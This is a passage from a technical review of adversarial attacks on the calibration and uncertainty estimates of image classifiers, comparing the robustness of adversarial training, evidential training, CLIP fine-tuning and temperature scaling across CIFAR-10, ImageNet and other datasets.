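On ImageNet, robust training made calibration much less vulnerable to attack. The worst attack multiplied the ordinary network's calibration error by almost 13 and the robust network's by 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the robust network's calibration also changed less under attack, but even without an attack it was worse than the ordinary network's under the strongest attack. Raising the confidence of the predicted class improved calibration in both robust networks, which suggests that they had been underconfident.

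Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, found the same tendency in a larger sample. They attacked 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 8,000 images from each dataset and 150 steps of PGD. One attack raises the probability of the predicted class, and the other pushes all the probabilities towards 1/K, as the maxi-min attack does under equal costs. Neither attack holds the predicted label fixed, so some of the change in calibration may come from changed labels.

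The paper reports a signed expected calibration error (ECE), which is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. (Its formula reverses the subtraction, but its text and results follow this convention.) It marks as unreliable the results for one CIFAR-10 network whose architecture obstructs gradient attacks. The other 14 networks were all underconfident on clean images, by 0.21 on average. The underconfidence attack raised this average to 0.30, while the overconfidence attack lowered it to 0.10 and moved each network's signed ECE closer to zero. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in a signed average, so a value near zero does not prove good calibration.

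The four newer ImageNet networks, with Swin or ConvNeXt architectures, had values from 0.16 to 0.19 on clean images and from 0.01 to 0.07 after the overconfidence attack. The four older networks, all ResNets, had values from −0.01 to 0.11 on clean images and were clearly overconfident after the attack, with values from −0.28 to −0.12.

Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a two-class model. Suppose a fraction z of the inputs that look like x belong to class A, and an attacker can shift the network's probability by β in either direction. A network that minimises cross-entropy on the attacked inputs then gives class A the probability

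α = z − β(2z − 1)

This output is always closer to one half than z is. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network outputs 0.74. A scan with a true malignancy risk of 5% would get 0.23, well above the threshold of 1/11, so an operator using that threshold would raise more false alarms after adversarial training. The model assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and treats β as fixed, although adversarial training aims to reduce β. It still shows why a network that fits its probabilities to attacked images can be underconfident on clean ones.

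Robustly trained networks are also vulnerable to attacks on unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from ten classes the networks had never seen, then used overconfidence attacks to lower the networks' uncertainty about the unfamiliar images. The chance that an unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a familiar one fell from 82% to 64% for one network and from 84% to 35%, which is worse than guessing, for another. A hospital that relies on uncertainty to flag unusual tissue could miss the scans that most need a doctor's attention.

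### Knowing which predictions to reject

A classifier that defers uncertain cases should be less certain about its errors than about its correct predictions. This depends on how it ranks cases by uncertainty, and a badly calibrated network can still rank them well. Sournac and colleagues tested this ranking on CIFAR-10 with seven kinds of adversarial training, using the same architecture, training budget and image augmentation for all. They scored each method by AUGRC, the share of all cases that the classifier accepts but gets wrong, averaged over every possible uncertainty cut-off, so a lower score is better.

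AUGRC mixes accuracy with ranking. If e is the error rate and r is the chance that a random error is more uncertain than a random correct prediction, then

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − r)

Solving for r separates the two. The table shows this separation for their results under AutoAttack (ε = 8/255) with basic augmentation. The last column is an estimate from the published averages.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC | Errors ranked correctly (r) |
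|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 98% |
| Standard, with weight perturbation | 53.6% | 11.6% | 97% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8% | 93% |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 55.9% | 11.3% | 94% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 93% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 14.0% | 93% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.4% | 10.7% | 97% |

IKL-AT had the highest accuracy under attack but ranked its errors less well than standard adversarial training did. This supports Sournac and colleagues' main conclusion that gains in robust accuracy do not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. But they go too far in calling IKL-AT and TRADES with weight perturbation comparatively weak on AUGRC under attack, since no other existing method in the comparison scores better.

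The ranking figures probably overstate how well every method performs. AutoAttack normally returns an unaltered image when it fails, so many of the correct predictions are on clean images. A method can also rank predictions well on average but still make some very confident errors. In a separate test with different augmentation, three of the strongest existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the risk at 5%.

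In evidential adversarial training, the researchers' own method, the network outputs a positive number α_c for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. Dividing each α_c by their sum S gives the predicted probabilities, and S indicates how much evidence the network has. During training, the attack uses the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the α_c, and a penalty pulls the attacked values towards the clean ones.

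Sournac and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 70.3% for the best existing trade-off to 71.8%, and lowered AUGRC from 7.7% to 6.5%, averaged over clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation. In ablations with one kind of augmentation, the full method had an AUGRC of 6.7%. Replacing the evidential loss on clean images with cross-entropy raised it to 7.9%, and removing weight perturbation, which also attacks the network's weights during training, raised it to 8.2%. The evidential loss therefore helps, but weight perturbation, an existing technique, helps at least as much. The paper measures only ranking, so its results do not show whether predictions with a stated probability of 0.12 would be right 12% of the time.

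### CLIP under attack

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written labels, including labels for classes it was never trained to recognise. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran three white-box attacks on it at ε = 1/255 and compared its uncertainty before and after. On most of 16 datasets, CLIP became less accurate but more confident. The attack objective probably explains much of this, since attacks that keep running after the label changes push the image further into the wrong class.

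Their remedy also uses a Dirichlet distribution, which they derive from CLIP's logits. They fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images from TinyImageNet, using a cross-entropy loss for the correct label and a penalty for any difference between the clean and attacked distributions. The table shows the average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

| Fine-tuning | Clean images | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 |
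|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross-entropy only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With a penalty on probabilities | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| With a penalty on the Dirichlet distribution | 54.2% | 30.6% |

The Dirichlet penalty mainly preserved accuracy on clean images. After training with a stronger attack, at ε = 2/255, the method also had a lower ECE under AutoAttack than the other fine-tuning methods, and the highest accuracy. The ablation measures only accuracy, so it cannot show which part of the method improved calibration or whether better calibration improved accuracy.

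One of the 16 datasets, PCAM, consists of small images of lymph-node tissue with or without tumour. The method reached only 51% accuracy on clean PCAM images, about what guessing would achieve, and 30% under AutoAttack. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how little PCAM resembles the photographs CLIP was trained on.

### Whether better calibration makes a network harder to attack

When a classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, temperature scaling does not change its labels. The same perturbations therefore fool the network before and after scaling, as with the film reviews. Better calibration cannot protect the label by itself, and can at most make the attacker's search easier or harder.

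Nor does it do much to protect the confidence. Obadinma and colleagues ran the maximum miscalibration attack on networks with and without temperature scaling. The ECE after the attack was

| Network and dataset | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.616 | 0.568 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.397 | 0.347 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 0.419 | 0.396 |

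The goal of the underconfidence attack is a tie between the top two classes, and dividing tied logits by any temperature leaves them tied. Temperature scaling can therefore change the gap between the two classes' probabilities only on images where the attack has not produced a tie.

The researchers' own defence, compression scaling, did much better, with an ECE of 0.218 on the first of these networks and 0.137 on the second. It gives each image its own temperature to move low confidences into a narrow, higher range. This lowers ECE because most predictions are correct and the attack has made them underconfident. The defence could be dangerous when one kind of error is worse for the operator than the other. If it raised the confidence of the benign scan from 0.88 to 0.96, the malignancy probability would fall from 0.12 to 0.04 and the operator would dismiss the scan, as they would after an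 overconfidence attack.

Good calibration can look harmful when different networks are compared. For each network, Ledda and colleagues measured the average range of uncertainty, or entropy, that an attacker could reach. The correlation between this range and underconfidence on clean images was about −0.77 across their 14 reliable CIFAR-10 networks and about −0.6 across the 8 ImageNet networks, so better calibrated networks tended to be easier to manipulate.

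This correlation is weak evidence of causation. An underconfident network has flatter probabilities, which narrows the range of its entropy whether or not it resists attack. For example, a network with a very high softmax temperature would assign a probability of nearly 1/K to each of K classes on every image, so its entropy would hardly change under attack. A fairer comparison would rescale every network to the same calibration on clean images before attacking it.

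Within a single network, the association can be reversed. A 2021 study by Qin and colleagues, cited by Emde and colleagues, found that inputs with poorly calibrated predictions are easier to attack. Closeness to a decision boundary could explain both, since a small change there can flip the prediction and the network may also misjudge its uncertainty.

Training has a clearer effect than calibration, though the effect depends on the method. In the experiments of Obadinma and colleagues with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training reduced the ECE after the maximum miscalibration attack from 0.606 to 0.431, but accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. Training on calibration attacks lowered accuracy less, to 84%, but also reduced the ECE less, to 0.504. The same attack raised the ECE of three networks from the RobustBench leaderboard much less, from 0.14–0.19 to 0.21–0.25. However, these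 networks were only 62% to 69% accurate and were already poorly calibrated before the attack.
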